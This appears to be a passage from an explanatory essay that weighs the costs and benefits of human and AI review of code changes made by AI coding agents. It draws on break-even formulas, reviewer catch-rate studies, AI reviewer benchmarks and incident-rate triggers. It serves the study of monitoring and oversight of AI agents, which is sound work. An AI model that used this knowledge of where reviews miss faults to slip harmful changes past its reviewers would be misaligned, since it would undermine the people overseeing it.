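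Testing the new model on old work can also help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes how, before releasing the model, OpenAI took recent conversations with the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply, and automatically labelled any safety problems. OpenAI warns that users' requests change over time and that old conversations are hard to reconstruct faithfully. For a coding agent, replacing only the last step would also miss problems that build up over a session. A company would learn more by having the new model redo a few hundred old tasks from the beginning in a copy of the company's systems.

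If a model also reviews the code, changing that model matters too. Yang, He and colleagues found that some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed some that older ones had caught, with regressions of 8.9% in some comparisons.

### When a review pays for itself

So far, the company has chosen the rate it tolerates without considering what a review costs. Let *q* be the chance that a change is harmful, *s* the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch, *L* the loss from a harmful change that gets through, and *r* the cost of a review. On average, reviewing a change prevents a loss of *q* × *s* × *L*, so review pays when

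*qsL* > *r*

Suppose that 0.5% of changes are harmful, each harmful change costs $20,000, and a review costs $40, or about 15 minutes for an engineer paid $300,000 a year. Reviews then break even if reviewers catch 40% of the harmful changes. A review is worth $50 if they catch half, but only $13.60 if they catch 13.6%.

Testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. They were deciding whether to approve commands, not reviewing code, so the figure may not apply to merge review. Several experiments have measured how many faults people find when they review code.

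### How many faults reviewers catch

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change with a planted security flaw. Overall, 45% found it, but the rate depended on the type of flaw. Some reviewers saw code open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field, and 65% of them noticed. Others saw code that failed to check a quantity that a user entered. Only 14 of these 66 reviewers (21%) noticed, and only seven of the other 52 found the flaw after being warned that the code contained a vulnerability. The change also contained an ordinary bug, which 52% of all reviewers found.

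Reviewers also find more security flaws when they are told to look for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a code change with two security flaws. One flaw put sensitive information into an error message, and the other used an outdated method to protect passwords. Of the 33 reviewers given no special instructions, 3% found the error-message flaw and 21% found the password flaw. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 46% found the error-message flaw and 61% found the password flaw. A checklist brought no further improvement.

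The table applies these rates to the same example, in which each percentage point caught is worth $1 per review:

| Fault that people were looking for | Share caught | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive error message, no special instructions | 3% | $3 |
| Outdated password protection, no special instructions | 21% | $21 |
| Unchecked quantity | 21% | $21 |
| Sensitive error message, told to look for security flaws | 46% | $46 |
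| Ordinary bug | 52% | $52 |
| Outdated password protection, told to look for security flaws | 61% | $61 |
| SQL injection | 65% | $65 |

A sentence of instructions turned a $40 review from a loss into a gain for both flaws that Braz and colleagues tested. The code was meant to contain no other faults, so the experiment couldn't show what reviewers might miss while focusing on security. But telling reviewers which harms matter most takes almost no effort, and a company that requires review after an incident should at least tell them what kind of incident it was.

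Reviewers in experiments may try harder and take longer than they would at work, though they also lack a colleague's knowledge of the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, reviewers found a median of 50% of planted faults but spent an average of 42 minutes on a small program. For an engineer who costs $300,000 a year, that time costs about $110, more than twice what the review would be worth in this example. A company that budgets for 15-minute reviews can't assume they will catch the same share of faults.

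### What an AI reviewer changes

An AI reviewer costs much less than a human one. Yang, He and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 bugs in public projects and asked models to review the changes that had introduced them. The best model, Claude Opus 5, listed 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, at an average cost of $2.97. The best model five months earlier listed 47.7%. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge. Results were up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

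AI reviewers do worse on faults that have already passed automated tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 55 wrong changes of this kind. The models caught between 22% and 55%, depending on the model and how much effort it used. These figures may be too low, because for 32 of the 55 changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. By contrast, in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models missed only about 1% of faulty short programs, but prompts that asked for an explanation led them to reject 14 to 16% of correct ones.

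False alarms add to the cost because someone has to look into them. If the reviewer wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless changes, and each false alarm costs *c* to resolve, review pays when approximately

*qsL* > *r* + *fc*

If an AI review costs $3 and raises false alarms on 15% of changes, each costing $40 to resolve, the total cost is $9 per change, of which $6 goes to false alarms. At the same *q* and *L*, the AI reviewer has to catch only 9% of harmful changes to break even. False alarms are common in practice. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 35.8% of the issues raised by CodeRabbit's reviewer were false positives.

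A person's review is worth less if an AI has already reviewed the change, because the person adds value only by catching problems the AI missed. Yang, He and colleagues estimate that people and the best model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark, 10.2 percentage points more than the model alone. In this example, the human review would cost $40 and add $10.20 of value. It would pay for itself only if a harmful change cost more than about $78,000.

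That estimate depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. They took about half of its bugs from reviewers' comments and half from later repairs, so people automatically "caught" about 50%. Human reviewers may also add more on private code, where the models did worse. Still, the calculation is some reason to reserve a second review, by a person, for changes that could do serious damage.

### Choosing a trigger by its cost

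The break-even rule also shows what incident rate should prompt a review. Rearranging it gives

*q* = *r*/(*sL*)

If a review costs $40 and catches half of the incidents, each of which would cost $20,000, reviews break even at an incident rate of 0.4%. The imaginary company's tolerated rate of 0.2% is below this, and a tripled rate of 0.6% is above it, so a trigger that separates these two rates is useful.

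Reviewing all 500 changes costs $20,000 a week. At the tolerated rate, this prevents an average of $10,000 in losses, so a week of unnecessary review wastes $10,000. At the tripled rate, it prevents $30,000, so each week of delay also costs a net $10,000. The table compares the triggers if each false alarm leads to one week of review and the incident rate triples once a year:

| Rule | False alarms, per year | Delay in detecting the tripled rate | Total |
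|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more in a week | $42,000 | $17,000 | $59,000 |
| Four or more in a week | $10,000 | $28,000 | $38,000 |
| Five or more in a week | $2,000 | $54,000 | $56,000 |
| CUSUM with a limit of three | $3,000 | $34,000 | $37,000 |
| CUSUM with a limit of four | $1,000 | $44,000 | $45,000 |

Having a rule matters much more than which rule a company chooses. A company would lose $520,000 by reviewing everything for a year at the tolerated incident rate, and the same amount by failing to review for a year at the tripled rate. If it doesn't want to maintain a CUSUM chart, it would lose very little by using a limit of four incidents a week instead.

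The catch rate matters more than the choice of trigger. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful changes, the break-even incident rate rises to about 1.5%, and full review loses money even after the incident rate has tripled. Restricting the agent's permissions or taking it off that kind of work would then be a better response to an alarm.
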